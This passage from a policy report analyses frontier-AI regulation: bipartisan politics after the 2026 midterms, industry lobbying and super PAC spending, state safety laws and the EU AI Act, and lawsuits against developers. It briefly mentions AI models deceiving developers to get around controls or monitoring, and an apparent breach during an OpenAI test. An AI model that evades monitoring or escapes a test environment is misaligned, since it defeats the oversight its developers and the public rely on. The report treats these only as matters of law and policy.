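| FRONTIER Act | One from each party | The authors parted over changes |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | One from each party | Became law |

Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. It passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by 409 to 2, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*. In April 2026, a bill to protect children from chatbots also cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026).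 Its sponsors included Hawley, Blumenthal and Warner.

The parties can legislate on AI together when the harm is familiar and the victims are easy to picture. Frontier safety is harder because the worst harms have not happened yet, the rules would apply to some of the country's most valuable companies, and negotiators keep tying the subject to preemption, which divides Republicans from one another and from most Democrats.

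Party competition still explains much of the timing. Semafor reported that many Democrats wanted to wait until after the election, when they could claim more credit, and that populist Republicans such as Hawley did not want to give AI companies anything that looked like a win. In mid-September, 107 House members, all Democrats, asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Among Republicans, loyalty to the President may matter more than hostility to Democrats. If Trump asked for a testing law, several Republican objections would probably disappear.

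The evidence therefore supports only part of the claim that divided politics cannot produce binding rules. Division has so far prevented a federal law on frontier models, but it has also protected the binding rules that states already had. In July 2025, a more united Republican Party would have passed the moratorium and stopped states from enforcing those rules for ten years. Quick, unified government action on AI would then have meant less regulation.

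### What the midterms changed

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That is a large share for a subject that barely featured in earlier elections, but the poll is a poor guide to what voters want because it asked about two issues together. Someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity prices may have no opinion about testing frontier models.

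When the new Democratic majorities take over in January, their committee chairs will be able to summon witnesses and issue subpoenas without Republican help. They have promised inquiries into AI companies and the administration's chip exports. They could demand OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face break-in, or the parts of METR's report that Anthropic removed.

Passing a law will be harder. Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 they usually need to end debate in the Senate. They could abolish that rule by majority vote, but the President's veto is in the Constitution, and overriding it takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If everyone voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The House and Senate have moved further from the President on the imaginary scale of strictness, and he has not moved. Tsebelis's theory predicts that this shift will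 not produce a new law unless Trump changes his mind or Democrats attach the rules to something he wants.

The defence bill may test that second possibility this winter. Both the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, support using it to tighten restrictions on selling AI chips to China. A similar deal on safety testing would have to offer Republicans something, most obviously preemption, but Democrats have less reason to concede that after their victory.

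They also have to settle which of them will write the bill. House Democrats were already discussing a cross-party AI group in July, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. In October Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, would not rule out a special committee on AI. By November some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one because it would take subjects away from theirs. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland favoured a joint House-Senate committee, but he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not said what he thinks of the idea.

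A special committee could develop expertise and consider AI as a whole, which would avoid splitting the next large bill among eight committees. But if it could only hold hearings and make recommendations, the existing committees would keep their power to stop its proposals. The House has a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members from both parties. The caucus plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions, but it cannot send a bill to the floor.

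Democrats also won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Those governments can pass AI laws without Republican votes or the President's signature, and Congress has not yet agreed to block those laws.

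## How companies influence the rules

Companies argue over proposed laws on frontier models, both in the states and in Congress. Critics fear this will lead to regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the industry it is meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a government can do things for companies that they cannot do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. Politicians supply these favours in return for votes and money. Customers have little reason to fight a rule that is worth a great deal to each company, because it costs each customer very little.

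The standard example of regulatory capture is American aviation. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between states, did not approve one new major carrier in 40 years, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column. But in 1978 Congress began to dismantle the Board's controls over the objections of most large airlines. Stigler's theory does not easily explain this reform, which suggests that capture can be undone.

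Lobbying is an attempt to influence officials, and it doesn't always result in capture. A company can lobby and lose, or tell officials something true that improves a bill. Officials can also come to depend on companies' expertise without any pressure or bad faith. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that when House Democrats set up a commission on AI in December 2025, they planned to "develop policy expertise in partnership" with AI companies and others. Members who learn about AI from its developers may come to see the problems as the developers do. Independent technical staff would help with this, but limits on donations would not.

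### Influence without lobbying

Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that businesses can influence governments without lobbying, which he called the "privileged position of business". In a market economy, companies decide where to build and whom to hire, and governments can forbid investments but rarely order them. Voters blame officials when jobs disappear, so officials try to keep businesses content, often without being asked.

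Texas tested this argument in 2026. The state has more than a quarter of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States, according to Goldman Sachs research cited in McHugh, Sutton and colleagues' *Big Tech goes down with GOP*. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, courted data centres, then paused new permits as the public turned against them. He lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wanted to go further. She has said she will keep a moratorium until the legislature protects water supplies and household electricity bills and ends the companies' tax incentives, according to IBTimes UK's *Silicon Valley's Trump Gamble Explodes in Its Face*.

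Lindblom's theory would predict more caution from both candidates. But data centres employ few people once they are built, so a governor loses fewer jobs by turning one away than by turning away a car factory. Hinojosa also has not yet had to govern with the consequences. A President has more to fear, because AI investment has supported share prices and growth across the country. Share prices fell overnight as Democrats won Senate seats, but recovered by early the next morning.

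### What the companies spend on lobbying

American law requires companies to disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. The table combines figures from two analyses by the campaign group Issue One, *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The 2025 figure for Anthropic comes from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

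| Company | 2025, $ million | April to June 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| Nvidia | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The 2025 figures add up to about $64 million, more than six times the annual budget of CAISI, the federal office that tests frontier models. In the second quarter of 2026, the six companies paid for 324 lobbyists, about three for every five members of Congress. But the totals do not separate AI from other subjects, and Meta and Alphabet also lobby about child safety, competition and many other issues.

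The specialist AI companies spend less on lobbying, but their budgets are growing faster. Anthropic's spending rose by more than 330% in 2025, and Nvidia's was nearly eight times its 2024 level. From July to September 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each (Infobae, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*). Meta still spent $5.9 million, more than the three combined (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

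Even these totals are approximate. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the three companies' combined spending for the quarter at $7.5 million, while the amounts they reported add up to $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying law's.

The filings also list what the lobbyists discussed. Anthropic's subjects included chip exports, children's online safety and who should pay for data centres' electricity. OpenAI's included security tests for its most advanced models and antitrust protection for companies that share information. However, Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that readers cannot tell from a listed subject whether the company supported or opposed a particular provision.

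### Money in the 2026 elections

The companies and their executives put far more into elections, mostly through super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not donate to candidates or coordinate spending with them.

The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants light federal regulation in place of state AI laws. Its main donors are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. One arm supports Democrats and another Republicans. According to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*, it shares a strategist with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and copied Fairshake's method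 of supporting friendly candidates in both parties and punishing critics.

Public First, which supports stricter rules, started a few months later to oppose it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First's super PACs. Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, the nonprofit in the same network, and specified that the money could not be used to influence the election of any candidate (Anthropic, 2026). The restriction matters less than it appears to, because money that pays for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns.

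Meta put $65 million into four committees of its own that focus on state elections, where the same amount of money has more effect. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* describes early spending on Republicans in Texas, where Meta is building three data centres, and on at least four races for the Illinois legislature. Its California committee spent about $1.2 million on Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor. Over the summer the committees returned $25 million to Meta, which called the refunds "adjustments" (The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026)).

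After the election, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed had won, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. The next table adds details of individual races from *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) and UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

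| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York House seat, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, $8 million against Alex Bores; Public First, $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a linked committee, $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
| Florida, governor | Leading the Future, over $2 million for Byron Donalds, Republican | Donalds won |
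| Montana and North Carolina House seats | Leading the Future, over $500,000 for two Republicans | Both lost |
| North Carolina House seat, Democratic primary | Public First, over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| California House seat | Public First, $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, Democrat | Wiener won |

Bores wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and Wiener wrote California's SB 53. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, which was meant to learn about AI in partnership with the companies. Part of the support for her primary campaign came from a network that Anthropic and its chief executive help to fund.

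Elon Musk spent more than all these committees combined, at least $445 million, mostly on Republicans. He controls xAI, but he also has rocket, car and satellite businesses, so counting all of this as AI money would be misleading.

### What the money can show

Leading the Future's 85% success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. A donation can add at most five percentage points to the chances of a candidate who is already 95% likely to win. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election while its network held $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). This pattern is more consistent with seeking grateful incumbents than with trying to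 decide which party won Congress.

Bores lost even though his supporters spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future did, so his defeat is weaker evidence of the industry's power than is often claimed. Nobody knows how he would have done if both sides had stayed out. The campaign against him may have mattered more for its effect on other politicians. Transformer reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was considering a weaker version of the RAISE Act shortly after the advertisements against Bores began. The advertisements may have intimidated her, but opponents of the law had other ways of reaching her, and the timing alone doesn't show which influenced her.

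Candidates also did not always adopt the views of the groups that funded their support. Donalds supported state AI regulation after Leading the Future had spent $2 million on him. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Voters did not always know what the money was for, either. An early advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, praised investment in American technology without mentioning AI.

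Corporate influence is hardest to detect when Congress doesn't act. A company that wants to stop a federal bill needs sympathetic members at only one of the points where it can be blocked. NDTV Profit argues that access to lawmakers is therefore useful for blocking or diluting a bill even when the donor's candidates lose elsewhere. This is plausible, but the same argument could be used to explain any inaction in Congress, including delays to AI bills that disputes over state powers and timing would have caused anyway. The text of the bills would provide better evidence, for example if an amendment included wording that a company had suggested.

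Issue One concludes that the industry's 2025 lobbying "paid off" and counts the President's December order against state AI laws among the industry's biggest wins. But the President had his own reasons for the order, and Congress had refused to pass the same policy despite the same lobbying.

### Companies that ask for rules

Stigler's theory gives reason to be suspicious when a company asks for regulation. In his September 2026 essay on slowing down AI, Amodei also asked Congress to require transparency and outside audits. David Sacks, who chairs the President's council of science advisers, replied that if the companies insisted on their preferred regulatory framework, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026)). He also called METR, the nonprofit that assessed Anthropic, "intertwined with Anthropic's investors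 and staff". Sacks has financial interests too. Issue One says that he and his venture capital firm hold more than 400 investments in AI-related companies that would benefit from a moratorium on state laws.

The argument that large companies capture regulation relies on fixed costs. An audit that costs $5 million a year takes 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million, but 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. The large company can therefore welcome a rule that its smaller rivals could not afford. *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, an article in Malone News, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, compares this with American meat inspection in 1906. The large Chicago packers supported federal inspection, which had opened European markets to them, and persuaded Congress to make taxpayers pay for it. Smaller packers had to comply too.

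The other reading is that people who build frontier models worry about them because they know them best. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first donation in February, it warned that AI might help people make weapons and that models might escape their users' control. The blogger Alberto thinks Amodei is mostly honest and notes that Amodei called for safety regulation before he had the power to bring it about. A company can have both commercial and sincere motives, so it is more useful to ask which it would follow if they conflicted.

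A company's support for rules that bind it is one clue to its motives. Amodei's plan would bind Anthropic and spare developers of smaller models, which is hard to reconcile with a plot against startups. But a rule can burden its supporter and still burden a rival more. The Townhall column identifies Meta, with its open models, as the competitor most exposed. Meta can easily afford an audit, but it could not recall a model that thousands of people had downloaded, so a rule requiring developers to keep every model under their control would favour Anthropic and OpenAI.

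The column also criticizes Amodei's essay for not mentioning product liability, which would make a company pay more when its products caused more harm. An omission from one essay is weak evidence of insincerity. Support for strict liability would be much stronger evidence of sincerity, because a large developer could not treat it as a small fixed cost.

Companies' private requests can be more revealing. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most capable models. A month later *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose models such as its own out of the AI Act's high-risk category. A company can consistently support one kind of rule and oppose another, but senators had heard only the first position. Issue One similarly accuses Meta of trying to add legal immunity for the industry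 to a children's safety bill during private negotiations.

How companies act when a bill is close to passing is also informative, because by then their support has consequences. In 2024 California legislators were close to passing SB 1047, an earlier and stricter safety bill by Wiener. Anthropic asked them to weaken it, especially by limiting the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. They made many of the changes, and Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic's behaviour is consistent with wanting either a workable law or credit for supporting a harmless one.

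OpenAI's position has since become less clear. On 9 September 2026, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills, according to Malone News. That year, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to the network fighting state laws, but he cancelled a second donation of the same size after OpenAI employees objected.

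So far, the public evidence that Anthropic is sincere about regulation is better than the evidence for OpenAI, but neither company has faced a strict federal bill that was close to passing. Representative Lori Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act could test Anthropic's sincerity, because the bill's audits of AI-assisted development would fall heavily on the company. If Anthropic supported the bill until the final vote, the capture theory would look considerably weaker.

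A company's motives for supporting a rule do not determine whether the rule is good. Federal inspection could keep bad meat off the market even if meatpackers supported it for selfish reasons. Congress can also guard against regulatory capture without knowing companies' motives, by exempting small developers, choosing the auditors itself and leaving liability in place. Motives are more useful for predicting which companies will still support a law once it delays one of their own products.

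### The limits of business influence

Public First's $63 million shows that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Stigler's theory works best when an industry agrees on what it wants, but AI companies disagree about state laws. Each network's spending can offset some of the other's, and legislators who defy one network can hope for help from its rival. But both networks promote AI and rely heavily on money from technology companies and investors, so competition between them offers little protection on questions where donors to both agree.

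Voters have also become a stronger counterweight to the industry. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good, and 76% opposed a new data centre in their community. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than they feared the industry's money. Graham's defeat in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, supports this view, although voters were also angry about the war with Iran. But companies' influence is usually greatest on details such as the wording of an audit requirement, which few voters follow.

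Leading the Future also damaged itself. Its attack on Bores made him nationally known and brought money to its opponents. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June. Its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's spending. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said in October that he would not give again. The network still plans to spend on the 2028 elections, and its spokesman pointed out after the results that AI regulation still needs 60 votes in the Senate.

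## State laws and European law as substitutes for federal law

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have. These laws could have much of the effect of a federal law if developers followed them everywhere or if other governments copied them.

The political scientist David Vogel described how this can happen in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them to keep Californian buyers. Congress later let other states adopt the same limits, and several did. Vogel used the term "California effect" for cases where strict rules in a large, rich jurisdiction lead to higher standards elsewhere. He contrasted it with the "Delaware effect", in which states compete for business by relaxing their rules.

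The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and wrote a book about it in 2020. The term describes how EU rules spread abroad because companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. For example, after the EU required phones to have a USB-C charging socket, Apple put one in the iPhones it sold worldwide. Foreign governments may then copy the rule. Companies that already pay to meet the EU's standard sometimes encourage this because they want their rivals at home to pay too.

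### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argues that the Brussels effect requires a large market, the capacity to regulate, strict standards, and "inelastic" targets, which cannot easily move away. She argues that it also requires "non-divisibility", meaning that a company cannot cheaply treat one market differently from the others.

The EU is a large market, with about 450 million residents. Training a model costs the same no matter how many customers use it, so a developer that left Europe would lose a lot of revenue and save little.

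The AI Act gives the European Commission strong powers over developers, but the Commission's capacity to use them is more doubtful because its AI safety unit has only about 40 people.

The EU's standards are strict compared with American federal law, which has none for frontier models, but they will stay strict only if EU officials are willing to keep them that way. In September 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, met senior officials outside Brussels to prepare a speech on the EU's priorities. The Indian Express reports that she and her commissioners have since been asking whether tougher rules would hurt Europe if other countries did not follow, and have reached no final conclusion.

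A company can escape a rule about what it sells in Europe only by giving up its customers there, since few Europeans would move abroad to use its products. Rules about how models are developed are easier to escape because engineers and computers move more readily than customers, and most frontier developers already train their models outside Europe.

Non-divisibility also depends on the stage of development. A developer normally trains one model for the whole world, because training a separate one for Europe would repeat much of the cost. If a European rule changes the training, users in Texas and Kenya get the changed model too. The AI Act takes advantage of this by requiring providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Its preamble says the duty applies wherever the training took place.

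Release is much easier to divide by region. A company can turn away European customers, launch later in Europe or add a filter only there. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, months later than in the United States, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a Llama model that could process images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Europeans had to wait or go without, and the rules did not make the models safer elsewhere. Privacy law seems to have been the main obstacle in both cases, but a company could respond to the AI Act in the same way.

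Published information spreads most easily. If a company puts a safety report on its website to satisfy California, officials in Brussels and Canberra can read it too. But a government that wants confidential reports has to pass its own law or persuade another government to share them.

California's courts can also reach OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta even if the companies stop selling to Californians, because they have their headquarters in the state. Bradford's conditions leave out this advantage. But the companies have influence over the state too. AI brought California $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California still sued OpenAI in November, although Lindblom's theory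 of business influence would predict that it treats Anthropic and OpenAI gently.

### The three state laws

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, he called it a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The table draws on the text of the three laws in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

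| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; protect whistleblowers | Same, without the whistleblower rules; register every two years | Same as California; register every year |
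| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

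Under all three laws, a large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine the developer for not following it. This makes the company's promises legally binding, but the company still decides what to promise. SB 53 lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, such as how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities and protects unreleased models from theft, but it sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

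The summaries of risks from internal use are more novel. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models. This gives the state some information about models that the public has never seen. But the developer makes the assessment, and if it is too optimistic, the summary will be too. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. METR's finding that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's research had accelerated would therefore not be enough to prove a violation.

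Which incidents companies must report matters more than whether they have 15 days or 72 hours to do so. All three laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Stolen model weights or a loss of control over a model count only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, defined with the same thresholds for casualties and damage as in the FRONTIER Act. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only outside tests designed to provoke this behaviour, and only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The breaches of Hugging Face and Medicare caused no known deaths or injuries. OpenAI would have had to report them only if they met every part of the definition of deception, and its lawyers could have disputed most of those parts.

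Illinois's audits could reveal more because the auditor is allowed to see unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor checks compliance and does not have to judge whether the framework is strong enough. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of suitable auditors, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

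None of the three laws lets a state block the release of a model it considers too dangerous. New York and Illinois forbid large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without registering, but the penalty is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register.

New York's law was tougher when the legislature passed it in 2025. That version prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut the penalties by 90% and signed the final text in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the result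 as closer to California's law and potentially easier for companies that operate in several states.

Other states have copied California, as Vogel's theory would predict, but this has not always raised standards. New York weakened its law to bring it closer to California's, while Illinois used California's law as a template and added audits.

### What SB 53 has changed so far

Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, and he does not appear to have done so yet. Employees can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting dangers. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said that it had complied, and that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Whether OpenAI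 complied therefore depends largely on the wording of a framework that it wrote itself.

The effect on companies' behaviour is hard to measure. Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. But according to the law's text, the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. For them, the main change was that they could now be fined for breaking a promise. The change was probably greater for developers that had published less.

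Outsiders also can't see the reports companies make to the state. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* has a confidential portal for incident reports and summaries of internal risks. These reports and summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. Secrecy may encourage companies to be candid, but it also means nobody outside government can check whether they have reported anything.

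Enforcement will need specialists. In November 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of supervising them, so the supervising offices need not depend entirely on state budgets.

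### The European AI Act

The European Commission designed the AI Act, which it proposed in April 2021, mainly as a product safety law. The proposal banned a few uses of AI and imposed detailed requirements on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants. This approach suited general-purpose models badly because the same model can help with almost any task.

After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament wanted binding duties for general-purpose AI models, while France, Germany and Italy favoured self-regulation through codes of conduct. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on two levels of duties. Most providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The AI Act presumes systemic risk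 when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, so these duties cover more models.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | An amendment postpones the high-risk rules |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
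| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | The postponed high-risk rules begin |

The 2026 amendment is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission still got its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on time, so the delay is better evidence of a weakening will to regulate high-risk uses than to regulate frontier models.

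The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, and it can ultimately take the model off the European market. Article 101 of the Act caps fines for large providers of general-purpose models at 3% of annual revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the cap would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the maximum penalty for a first violation of the state laws.

The AI Office began enforcement in August 2026 by requesting information. Some older models have until 2027 to comply, but more than 30 companies had not published summaries of their training data, which suggests that many providers ignored the duty to publish them during the year when nobody could fine them.

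The Commission also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which can alert it to dangerous models. But it appointed the panel only in June 2026, two months before enforcement began. Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the Act who resigned from the Commission in 2024, told Satariano and Kang that officials had meant to pass the law first and think about implementation later. An amendment is meant to partly remedy this by giving the AI Office more resources.

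#### The exemption for testing

The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, so laboratories don't have to justify every experiment, but this also leaves incidents like the Hugging Face breach in what The Indian Express calls a murky area. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had meant its test to stay in an isolated environment.

Two duties partly limit the exemption. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which may happen before release. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model. The Commission could argue that a company that sells a model in Europe has to answer for how it tested that model. This argument would not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use in California.

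SB 53 covers a frontier model as soon as training begins, because it defines a frontier developer as anyone who has started to train one. The American laws therefore apply earlier than European law does, but the European law allows much heavier penalties.

### Taking developers to court

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They rely on California's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

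The complaint quotes the companies' leaders on the danger of AI. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at one in four. Such statements help show that the companies could foresee harm, but not that any particular model is unlawful.

The nonprofits must first show that they have lost money or property, as the law requires of private plaintiffs. They say that threats from AI forced them to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofits may well meet this requirement. Getting the order they want will be harder, because a judge would have to decide what counts as a new model and how safe it must be before work can resume, under a statute that has no provisions on AI. A narrower order, such as one requiring better isolation of tests, seems much more likely.

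California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the breach. He alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. He wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

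Press reports of Bonta's complaint describe claims of public nuisance and unfair competition but mention none under SB 53. SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident may be part of the reason. General laws let him act on conduct that SB 53 barely covers, which fits Dickinson's defence of general legal standards.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta as saying the breach was "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. This is a weak defence if OpenAI broke the law, but lawsuits are limited in that a court order against OpenAI would not bind Google, even though Google's lawyers would take note of it.

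Other states are asking for much more. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT's users, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. The pause is not clear evidence that the lawsuit worked, because the judge had not ruled on the request and industry leaders were calling for a slowdown that same month.

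Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. Researchers have no agreed test for such alignment, so a judge would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had complied.

Even a lawsuit that fails can give a government information, because a court can make a company hand over documents and make its executives testify under oath. But lawsuits are often slow. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint for public nuisance in 2000, other California cities and counties joined, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. A judge can issue a preliminary order much sooner, but usually only if the plaintiffs seem likely to win.

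### Do the laws add up to a workable floor?

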